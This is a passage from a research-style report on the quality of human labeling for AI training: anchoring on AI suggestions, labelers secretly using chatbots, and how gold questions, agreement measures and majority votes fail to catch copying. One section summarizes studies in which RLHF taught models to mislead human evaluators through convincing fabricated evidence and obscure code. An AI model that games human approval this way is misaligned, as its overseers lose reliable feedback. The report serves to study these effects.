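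The incentives in the two tasks were very different. For the entrance photographs, a labeler with 75% accuracy had about a 52% chance of winning the bonus, and one with 85% accuracy had about an 83% chance. That improvement was worth 92p, six times the 15p in the generous example for the emissions task. The photograph labelers also had to meet a fixed standard, while participants in the emissions task competed against each other. Someone who doubted they could beat 90% of the participants had little reason to try harder.

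Knowledge probably mattered too. In Laux and colleagues' study, people who took longer were more accurate if they had clear rules, but not if they had one of the other sets of instructions. Looking more carefully won't help someone decide whether a ramp needs a handrail if they don't know the rule. Catching many of the errors missed in the emissions task also required knowledge, which a bonus can't provide.

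AI suggestions may also have weakened the incentive. Someone who classifies a photograph from scratch has to look at it to do better than guessing, but someone given a suggestion can accept it without looking. To test this, researchers would have to offer the same bonus for the same task with and without suggestions.

For a vendor, the cheapest improvement may be to find out which errors labelers miss and explain those errors better. A larger bonus is more likely to help once labelers know what to look for.

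### Ten seconds or twenty-five

When researchers set the time limits, they can separate the effect of time from the habits of people who choose to work slowly. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in two early experiments on Mechanical Turk, reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They treated anchoring as a trade-off: people start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting once further thought no longer seems worthwhile. If so, more time should lead people to correct more of the AI's errors.

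In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using facts such as past failures and absences along with a simple statistical model's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. The researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions to make them wrong. Participants disagreed with 48% of these when they had 10 seconds and with 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had.

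If the result carried over to labeling, the extra 15 seconds would cost 7.5 cents per item at $18 an hour. If 5% of suggestions were wrong, labelers would catch about one more error per 100 items, at a cost of roughly $8. To reduce that cost, Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time only when the AI has low confidence. They proved that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence items and never raises it on high-confidence ones.

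A study tested the idea on 479 people, using a model that had less information about the students than the participants did. The table shows the participants' accuracy on all items and on those where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Condition | All items | AI wrong, low confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every item | 61.5% | 36.4% |
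| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if it had low confidence, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people more time on low-confidence items helped little until they also learned why they had the extra time. Even then, they did much worse on these items than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. This is over-reliance, which means that people do worse with the AI's help than without it when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI's correct answers offset the errors it caused. The AI alone scored 60%.

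As a side effect of the policy, when people didn't see the AI's confidence, they agreed with its high-confidence answers 84% of the time, compared with about 88% under the other time schedules. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses on doubtful items made the AI seem worse than it was.

### Was it bias?

Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that the participants were behaving reasonably. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate and had chosen practice examples consistent with that figure. In the first experiment's main task, after the reversals, the AI was right only 58% of the time.

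In Rastogi and colleagues' model, a person multiplies the odds from the evidence by the odds from the AI's answer, and anchoring means giving the AI's answer too much weight. Suppose the facts about a student favor "pass" by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts "fail", and nothing else favors either answer. If the AI is 85% accurate, its answer favors "fail" by 5.7 to 1, so a person who weighs both correctly should follow it. If it is 58% accurate, its answer favors "fail" by only 1.4 to 1, and the person should overrule it. Someone who believed the researchers' 85% figure would therefore wrongly follow a 58% accurate AI, even without giving its answer too much weight.

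Collins also points out that the effect of time in the first experiment was barely significant, with an estimated rise in disagreement of 0.01 per second (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.018). The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and did not publish their data. Disagreement with the AI also can't show whether people were adjusting from an anchor or had decided to follow the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to.

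Collins's objection persuasively explains why people followed the AI. It matters less to a developer who wants to know how many errors get through, because a labeler who trusts an inflated accuracy figure will miss them whether or not that trust counts as a bias. Vendors that advertise their AI's accuracy to labelers could cause the same problem if the AI performs worse on new data. Collins also thinks, more broadly, that people overrule good algorithms more often than they follow bad ones, so extra time could do harm if labelers used it to reject correct answers.

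### When three minutes isn't enough

A few more seconds of checking won't help much if the AI's errors are hard to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. They had people judge the output of two small language models from before and after this training. One model answered questions about long texts, and the other wrote programs.

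The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each answer, with texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that much. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Training the model made people approve its output more often, but the output barely became more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output, counting only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

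| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong output accepted before | After | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, model of human judgements on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% given in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%.

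Low pay doesn't explain the mistakes. People earned $3 for judging an answer correctly and $1.50 for judging it incorrectly, and up to $9 for judging a program correctly. Someone who was always right could make up to about $60 an hour. People also didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

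The models' errors had also changed. The question-answering model became better at inventing convincing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tended to write. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct output, the models misled people far less often.

In the incentive model, this kind of training lowers the chance of noticing an error. In the first row of the table, people caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% after it. With the audit rate, error rate and penalty from the original example, that drop would reduce the value of checking from about 2.95 cents to about 1.75 cents. Labelers would therefore have less reason to check when errors are more convincing.

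### Problems with the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far these results apply to ordinary AI training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each text during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, didn't see the text at all. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound correct.

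Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, this time with the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they changed more than one thing at once. When they restored the information problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

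The programming results are less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues reply there that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The original paper didn't explain this choice, and a developer with enough computing power could easily avoid both limits. Still, the reply describes a real problem. If labelers have three minutes for a text that takes fifteen to read, they may reward a convincing argument over a correct one,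 even when the model can read everything.

*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study, offers some support for the general concern, though it did not repeat Wen and colleagues' timed tests. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured in a marketplace-based test, including unsupported claims and true but misleading statements.

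The human judgements in Wen and colleagues' experiment are useful evidence about time limits, even if the training was unusual. Before this training made the wrong output more convincing, motivated, well-paid people accepted between 30% and 47% of it. The researchers didn't vary the time limits, so we can't tell from their data how many of those errors people would have caught with another ten minutes. The extra time would have at least doubled the cost of each programmer's judgement.

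## How often do labelers use AI without permission?

Nobody has published a rate of unauthorized AI use among labelers in commercial AI training. Researchers have measured hidden AI use only on online marketplaces, mostly among people doing short writing tasks, and their estimates range from zero to 84%. Much of that variation comes from differences between platforms and between kinds of evidence.

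### Summaries of medical papers

The first estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), published in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The researchers paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. An earlier study had used the same task before ChatGPT existed, so they had summaries that were certain to be written by people. They generated others with ChatGPT and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. In tests it was right 99% of the time. GPTZero, a general-purpose AI detector, recognized only 6 out of 10 ChatGPT summaries.

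The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a better than even chance of being AI-written, and 15 of the 46 (33%) at least a 98% chance. The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two figures, but with so few summaries the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The task page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the researchers used to check the classifier. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because 41 of the 46 summaries involved some, and people often reused passages from the abstract. The 13 summaries that had almost no text in common with the abstract were more suspicious, and the classifier attributed 10 of them to AI.

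In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July and estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers had used AI. Later that month they randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task. In some versions they asked workers not to use AI, either directly or by hinting at it with a request for a summary in the worker's own words. In some versions they made copying harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each version.

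| Request | No barrier | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with either barrier, cut the estimated share who used it from 27.6% to about 16%. So roughly one worker in six apparently still used AI despite the request and the barrier. The figures from Mechanical Turk and from the top row measure milder behavior, since nobody had told those workers to avoid AI.

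When the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT, the figures were lower. With no barrier, 15.8% of people who got no request admitted it, compared with 3.0% of those who got a direct request, although the classifier's estimate was nearly the same for both groups. The request may have discouraged people from admitting AI use more than it discouraged them from using AI. But each group had only about 80 people, and in the versions without copy and paste, admissions rose from 4.9% to 9.1% with a direct request.

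The researchers also looked for people who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. They found 31, and only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT.

### What pasting gives away

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, relied mainly on traces of this kind. In July and August 2025 they gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and open questions, and recorded what the participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from somewhere else. They also flagged anyone who had pasted at least once for every open question or who admitted using AI. One participant pasted an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", text from a pop-up on ChatGPT's page, and deleted those words before submitting.

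| Platform and version | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, no copy and paste | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The last figure rests on other signs, because the paste rules couldn't apply.

The two groups differ by only four people (8% of 50), which is weak evidence that the request not to use AI stopped its use completely. Even if the request had made no difference, all four would have ended up in the same group about 12% of the time. Xu and Malkin call the result inconclusive but still recommend asking, because a request might have some effect and makes the researchers' expectations clear.

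Estimates of hidden AI use on Prolific were around 30% in 2023 and 8% in 2025, but they aren't comparable, because the 2023 estimate came from a classifier, which can flag people who leave no trace of pasting. A closer match from 2023 is 10.9%, the share of unrestricted workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught through impossible speed or stray ChatGPT text. The tasks also differed, and people have more reason to use a chatbot for a medical abstract, as in 2023, than for their own feelings about drones, as in 2025.

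The Mechanical Turk figure may be a poor guide to what ordinary workers do. About 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few operators may have controlled many of the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of surveys that an AI appeared to have completed by itself. These made up 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk, but there was very little sign of them on nearly all the other platforms.

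Paste records can flag people who didn't use AI and miss people who did. Someone who drafts every answer in a word processor looks like an AI user, while someone who gives a chatbot a screenshot and pastes only one or two of its answers does not. Retyping a chatbot's answer leaves no paste record, though Xu and Malkin point out that this would save no time. They could not confirm which of the people they flagged had used AI.

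The method may also be going out of date. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three browser agents, AI systems that can operate a web page for their user. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the existing rules would have caught it. Anthropic's Claude entered text without producing any paste or keyboard events, although a researcher could treat the absence of both as a sign of AI use. When the survey asked for answers from people only, Claude and Google's Gemini each refused on all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it on 7 of 30.

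### What researchers notice

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI use in their data.

That is the share of researchers who noticed AI use, which can differ greatly from the share of workers who used AI. If only 1% of workers used AI and it always showed, a researcher with 100 participants would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. But researchers surely miss some cases. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed AI use, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. The survey may also have attracted people who already considered this a problem. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey,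 which the instructions didn't forbid.

The 44 researchers most often mentioned an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 64%. Fast work may be a poor clue, because the participants Xu and Malkin flagged in their survey took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and most flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, where people may have several tasks open at once. Still, a researcher who discarded only the fastest responses would have kept many flagged ones.

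After finding AI-written answers, 57% of the researchers excluded them and 39% rejected the workers' submissions. But 14% left such answers in their data with no special treatment, so anyone who later trains or tests a model on that data could mistake them for human writing.

### Dismissals at OpenAI's vendors

Commercial labelers work under stricter rules. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports for 404 Media that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people, some of whom read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize its replies. One contractor told Cox that using AI was the surest way to lose the job quickly, and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

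Some contractors review other people's work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, frequent em dashes and very fast completion. They sometimes post examples in a group chat for a second opinion. An internal document forbids reviewers to use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct their grammar with Grammarly. It also bans GPTZero and every other AI detector as unreliable.

An unreliable detector could lead to unfair dismissals. Suppose 10% of labelers use AI, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 labelers, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45, so a third of the accused would be innocent. The document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, which should reduce such mistakes. It also tells them not to reveal why they suspect someone, because that would help people hide their AI use, but this would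 make it hard for an innocent labeler to answer the accusation.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said it immediately removes contractors from a project when it confirms that they have broken this rule.

According to Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, a New Scientist investigation found that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots such as ChatGPT for their tasks, against company rules. A forum thread started by a user called Infrapink quotes two such workers, apparently from the magazine's 2026 article "People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it". One of them, Alice, feels "not in the slightest" guilty. She says that only "the sloppiest of users"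 get caught, and that she easily avoids it by telling the chatbot to leave out em dashes and other typical signs of AI writing.

None of these reports gives a rate. "Many" and "tons" could mean 2% or 50% of labelers, and the number of dismissals wouldn't give the rate without knowing what share of AI users vendors catch. If a vendor dismissed 2% of its labelers for using AI and caught one user in five, 10% would be using it. If it caught one in twenty, the figure would be 40%. Alice's account suggests that vendors mostly catch careless users, but she has never been caught herself and isn't well placed to know how many others have.

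### Screenshots

Some vendors also watch labelers' screens. The other worker in Infrapink's thread, Bob, worked for Outlier, which used Hubstaff to take screenshots of labelers' desktops at random intervals. Bob had secretly used AI for training tasks before Outlier promoted him to a role that included catching others who did the same. He searched the screenshots for signs of AI models. He says management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning", so labelers may not always have known whether they were breaking a rule.

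A screenshot shows a chatbot only if its window is visible at that moment. If a program takes screenshots at random, once every *m* minutes on average, and the chatbot is visible for a total of *t* minutes, the chance of capturing it at least once is 1 − e^(−t/m). With a screenshot every 10 minutes on average and a chatbot visible for 30 seconds per task, the chance is about 5% for one task and 95% over 60 tasks. Regular use on the monitored computer would therefore almost certainly appear in the screenshots.

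Someone still has to review the screenshots. If reviewers open only one in twenty, the chance of discovery over 60 tasks falls from 95% to about 14%. Reviewing more takes more labor, which the vendor has to count as quality control. Screenshots also won't reveal AI use if a labeler photographs the task with a phone and reads the chatbot's answer there.

Xu and Malkin consider screen recording a last resort for research surveys because it intrudes on privacy and people can still get around it. Outlier's screenshots are less thorough than a continuous recording, but they capture whatever else is on the screen of a labeler's home computer at the time, including private messages.

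### Why do labelers use it?

Piece rates give labelers a reason to use AI. The summaries on Mechanical Turk paid $1 for an estimated four minutes' work, or $15 an hour. A labeler who could produce one in a minute with a chatbot would earn $60 an hour while tasks were available. Suppose dismissal would cost this labeler two weeks of work at 29 hours a week and $15 an hour, or $870. The extra $45 an hour would cover that loss after about 19 hours, so using the chatbot would be profitable for anyone who expected to work longer than that before being dismissed.

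Labelers paid by the hour save effort by using AI, but don't earn more money. One of the dismissed contractors told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said the work had brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. Some labelers may use AI out of habit. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment on Prolific, workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task, and younger workers were also more likely to use it.

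Other labelers want help with language. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 participants in online studies who used AI to polish their answers instead of creating them. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about such uses. Of the 120 who gave an opinion, 22 named grammar or editing help as acceptable and six named support for non-native speakers, while 14 thought workers should never use AI. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects may not use even Grammarly. There is some reason for this caution, because a model asked to tidy a sentence can also change its meaning. But the rule gives fluent writers an advantage even when a less fluent labeler has better judgement about the answer under review.

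### When a ban lowers measured quality

AI-written work often scores well. The study of medical papers on Prolific measured a summary's quality by the share of essential keywords it kept, because an earlier study had found that this share closely matched human ratings. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40.1% of the keywords, and those it attributed to people kept 31.2%. If 27.6% of the summaries came from AI, the average would be 33.7%. A ban that ended AI use and changed nothing else would lower the average to 31.2%, so a developer who looked only at this score would think the ban had made the data worse.

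The researchers found another drawback to directly asking people not to use AI. Among people who apparently wrote their own summaries, those who had been asked kept 6.2% fewer keywords. Undetected AI summaries in the other groups can't explain much of this difference, because the classifier would have to have missed far more of them than its test results suggest. The people who were asked may have strayed further from the abstract's wording to avoid seeming to copy, but the experiment didn't test that.

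The AI summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. Xu and Malkin saw the same combination in their drone survey. When they asked how drone operators should handle personal data, the answers they suspected of being AI-written had a median of 31 words and four themes, while the others had 12 words and one theme. A reader grading these answers one by one would probably prefer the longer ones. But 30% of the human answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers, so a company that relied on the longer answers would have underestimated how many people wanted this.

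Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants a good summary of a medical paper, the AI's may be better than the labeler's, but the developer could get it directly for less than a cent instead of paying a labeler $1. One researcher told Velutharambath and colleagues that there is no reason to use crowdworkers if AI output is good enough. But a developer who wants human judgement doesn't get it when labelers use AI, and a vendor that ranks labelers by measured quality could reward those who do.

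Technical barriers can backfire more directly. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. In addition, 14% of the responses had no keystroke data, so those participants may have switched off the code that blocked pasting. The barrier probably reduced AI use, but many people who could no longer paste an answer didn't write a proper one. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it, which also preserves their best evidence of AI use.

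### Ratings leave less evidence than writing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from writing tasks. Much of the work that AI developers buy consists of choosing between two answers or giving a score, and the methods described so far work badly on those tasks. Retyping a chatbot's 100-word summary takes about two and a half minutes at 40 words a minute, so most people paste it. Copying a chatbot's choice between two answers takes one click, which involves no pasting and leaves no writing style for a reviewer to recognize.

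The labeler still has to show the chatbot the two answers. Copying them from the task page would leave a record, but photographing them with a phone would not. Reading two 500-word answers takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute, while a chatbot can compare them in seconds. A labeler who wanted to look careful could do something else for a while before clicking.

Some projects ask labelers to explain their ratings, which gives reviewers text to examine. For example, the contractors on OpenAI's projects write criticisms of ChatGPT's replies. But a labeler can take the rating from a chatbot and write the explanation unaided, so a human-written explanation doesn't prove that the labeler chose the rating.

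People who use AI for writing don't necessarily use it to answer multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin included one that tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the participants suspected of using AI did, compared with 91% of the others. At least some of the suspected AI users probably clicked on an answer without reading properly, which takes less work than asking a chatbot.

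The same participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether these answers came from a chatbot or from random clicking.

Developers face the same difficulty with ratings, because reviewers can't tell from a single rating whether it was honest, random or copied from an AI. A contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. To tell the difference, reviewers would need to compare many ratings from the same person statistically with an AI's answers to the same items.

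## Can quality control detect copied judgement, and what is lost when it does not?

The standard checks on labelers' work mostly fail to detect copying from a good AI, and some reward it. Vendors test labelers on questions with known answers, measure how often they agree with each other, time their work and have a second person review it. These checks can expose someone who clicks at random, but a labeler who copies usually correct answers can look better than one who does the work. The developer then loses much of the labelers' ability to correct the AI's mistakes, even though overall accuracy barely changes.

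Suppose labelers answer yes-or-no items and are right 80% of the time, while a chatbot is right 90% of the time and makes errors unrelated to theirs. "Yes" and "no" are equally common and equally hard to get right. If each labeler copies the chatbot on a random half of the items, each labeler's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. A vendor that scores labelers one at a time would see only an improvement.

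### Gold questions

*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) lists several uses for gold questions, which are measuring labelers' expertise and attention, training them, and giving them feedback as they work. A vendor might, for example, keep only labelers who get at least 16 of 20 gold questions right.

| Labeler | Accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0.6% |
| Works unaided | 80% | 63% |
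| Copies the chatbot half the time | 85% | 83% |
| Always copies the chatbot | 90% | 96% |

The test works well against random clicking, but it removes 37% of the labelers who do the job properly and only 4% of those who never think about an item.

Researchers still rely on similar checks. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 researchers had noticed AI use despite taking precautions. Of these, 19 had included attention checks, questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. The paper also cites evidence that AI-generated answers can pass standard quality checks.

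Gold questions are harder to write for preference labels, because two careful people may prefer different answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes this point about data for language models, where quality control relies on an honor code or cumbersome expert checks. It proposes using a reward model to help choose the gold questions. If this method favors pairs with an obvious winner, they will probably be easy for a labeler's chatbot too.

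A vendor could instead choose gold questions that the chatbot gets wrong. On ten of these, an unaided labeler would average eight right answers, one who copies half the time would average four, and one who always copies would get none. Flagging anyone with five or fewer right answers would catch 83% of the half-time copiers and wrongly flag 3% of the unaided labelers. But the vendor would need reliable human answers to about 100 items to find ten such questions, and the questions would lose their value if the chatbot improved or labelers switched to a different chatbot.

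### Agreement

When there is no known answer, vendors often check whether labelers agree with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used measure, corrects for this:

**alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance**

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how much correcting for chance can matter. The three researchers, all PhD students, independently applied coding rules based on 14 political science studies to 100 texts from each. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues and 88% of the time on whether one concerned fiscal policy, yet alpha was only 0.37 for commercial issues and 0.73 for fiscal policy. Few texts concerned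 commercial issues, so people who mostly answered "no" would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance.

Alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is, but not for agreement that comes from copying the same source. In the chatbot example, two unaided labelers agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If each copies the chatbot half the time, each is right on 90% of the items that the chatbot gets right, and they agree on 82% of those. Where the chatbot is wrong, each is right only 40% of the time, and they agree on 52%. Overall, they agree on 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 52% = 79% of items. Since "yes" and "no" are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so copying raises alpha from 0.36 to 0.58.

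Fort and Sagot (2010) observed a similar pattern in a small early study of AI suggestions, *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*. They had two people mark the grammatical category of every word in 50 English sentences. Later, the same people labeled the sentences again by correcting the output of two programs. One program was 96.4% accurate and labeled half of the sentences, and the other was 81.6% accurate and labeled the rest.

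| Way of working | Chance-corrected agreement | Accuracy of stronger labeler | Accuracy of weaker labeler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By hand | 0.947 | 98.1–98.4% | 94.1–94.6% |
| Correcting the better program | 0.983 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Correcting the worse program | 0.944 | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The better program helped the weaker labeler, so the rise in agreement partly reflected a real improvement. But the stronger labeler became no more accurate, and their errors were more systematic with the program's suggestions than when they worked by hand. For example, they marked past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program tended to make.

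The experiment used two people and 50 sentences they had already seen, so it can't show how common this is. Beck and colleagues cite it and warn more broadly that agreement among labelers may overstate quality when they see the same suggestions.

Agreement may not reveal that an AI has replaced one of the labelers. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) removed one person at a time from a group, substituted an AI's labels and recalculated alpha. In a set of film ratings, the change was small enough for the AI to count as statistically equivalent to a person. In a set of political fact-checking labels, the test couldn't establish equivalence, but that doesn't prove the AI stood out. The researchers were testing whether an AI could replace a labeler, but the result also matters to vendors trying to detect such a replacement.

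Checking crowdworkers' labels against those of careful experts could even favor copying. Nakamura and colleagues had 165 crowdworkers label a sample of the same texts, and the crowdworkers agreed with the PhD students less than recent AI models did. A vendor that ranked these crowdworkers by agreement with the students would probably have placed someone who secretly used a good model near the top.

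Agreement can also rise without any copying. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one set of unclear instructions, alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A vendor that sees a similar rise needs to know whether it came from better instructions or from labelers copying a better chatbot.

### Time and second reviews

Timing checks catch labelers who answer faster than anyone could read. Velutharambath and colleagues consider unusually fast work a good reason to exclude an answer, whether or not the person used AI. But a labeler who copies an answer can wait before submitting it, and a single click leaves little trace in the keystroke records that Xu and Malkin recommend.

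A minimum time per label can remove much of the financial reward for copying when labelers are paid by the label. At 25 cents per label, someone who copies an answer every 5 seconds earns $180 an hour, but only $15 if they have to spend a minute on each one. The minimum is less effective if the labeler does other paid work while waiting, and labelers on hourly pay lose no money by waiting.

Review by a second labeler works only if that person's judgement is independent. Suppose the first labeler always copies the chatbot, and a reviewer answers the same 100 items without seeing the first answers. An unaided reviewer disagrees on 26 items, including 8 of the chatbot's 10 errors and 18 items where the reviewer is wrong. A reviewer who copies the chatbot half the time disagrees on 13 items and catches 4 errors. A reviewer who always copies never disagrees, and a manager could easily mistake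 that agreement for excellent work.

Many reviewers also see the first labeler's answer. Survey researchers call this dependent verification, and Beck and colleagues based their emissions experiment on a theory of its weaknesses, which holds that reviewers try to save effort, use mental shortcuts, trust sources they like, and assume the first answer had some logic behind it. Hiding that answer should reduce these problems, but the review still won't be independent if both people see the same AI suggestion.

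### What happens to a majority vote?

Developers often buy several labels per item and take the majority. If each of five labelers is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are right is

**10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵**

For unaided labelers, *p* is 0.8 and the majority is right 94.2% of the time. For labelers who copy the chatbot half the time, *p* is 0.9 where the chatbot is right (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.4 where it is wrong (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8).

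| Share right | Chatbot right (90% of items) | Chatbot wrong (10% of items) | All items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One labeler, unaided | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One labeler, copying half the time | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Majority of five, unaided | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority of five, copying half the time | 99.1% | 31.7% | 92.4% |

Each labeler has become more accurate, but the accuracy of the majority vote has fallen from 94.2% to 92.4%. The loss is small because copied answers help on the 90% of items where the chatbot is right. On the 10% where the chatbot is wrong, the majority vote used to be right 94.2% of the time and is now right only 31.7% of the time.

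Copying also changes which errors remain. The majority label of five unaided labelers is wrong on 5.8 items in 100, and the chatbot also gets about 0.6 of those 5.8 items wrong. With copying, the majority label is wrong on 7.6 items in 100, and 6.8 of those 7.6 errors are the chatbot's. A model trained on these labels would learn the chatbot's mistakes, and a test that used them as its answer key would put the chatbot's accuracy at 96% instead of its true 90%.

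Buying more labels doesn't solve the problem. Increasing the number of unaided labelers from 5 to 11 raises the majority's accuracy from 94.2% to 98.8%. If the labelers copy the chatbot half the time, the same increase leaves accuracy at 92.4% and lowers the share of the chatbot's errors they correct from 31.7% to 24.7%. When the chatbot is wrong, most of the labelers are wrong too, so a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer. In this example, a large enough group would correct nearly all the chatbot's errors if labelers copied less than 37.5% of the time, but would reproduce nearly all of them if they copied more than that.

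### The effective number of labelers

The effective number of labelers is another way to express the earlier formula for averaging labels with correlated errors. With a correlation of *r*, *n* labelers reduce random error as much as the following number of independent ones:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Five labelers at *r* = 0.3 provide as much information as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent labelers. If each label costs 60 cents, the developer pays $3 per item, or about $1.32 for the equivalent of one independent label. The effective number of labelers can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, uses this limit to explain why adding judges beyond about three brings little gain.

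In the copying example, *r* is calculated with the same formula as error consistency. Two independent labelers with 85% accuracy would agree on 74.5% of items, but the two in the example agree on 79%, so *r* = (0.79 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.18. Five such labelers are therefore worth about 2.9 independent ones.

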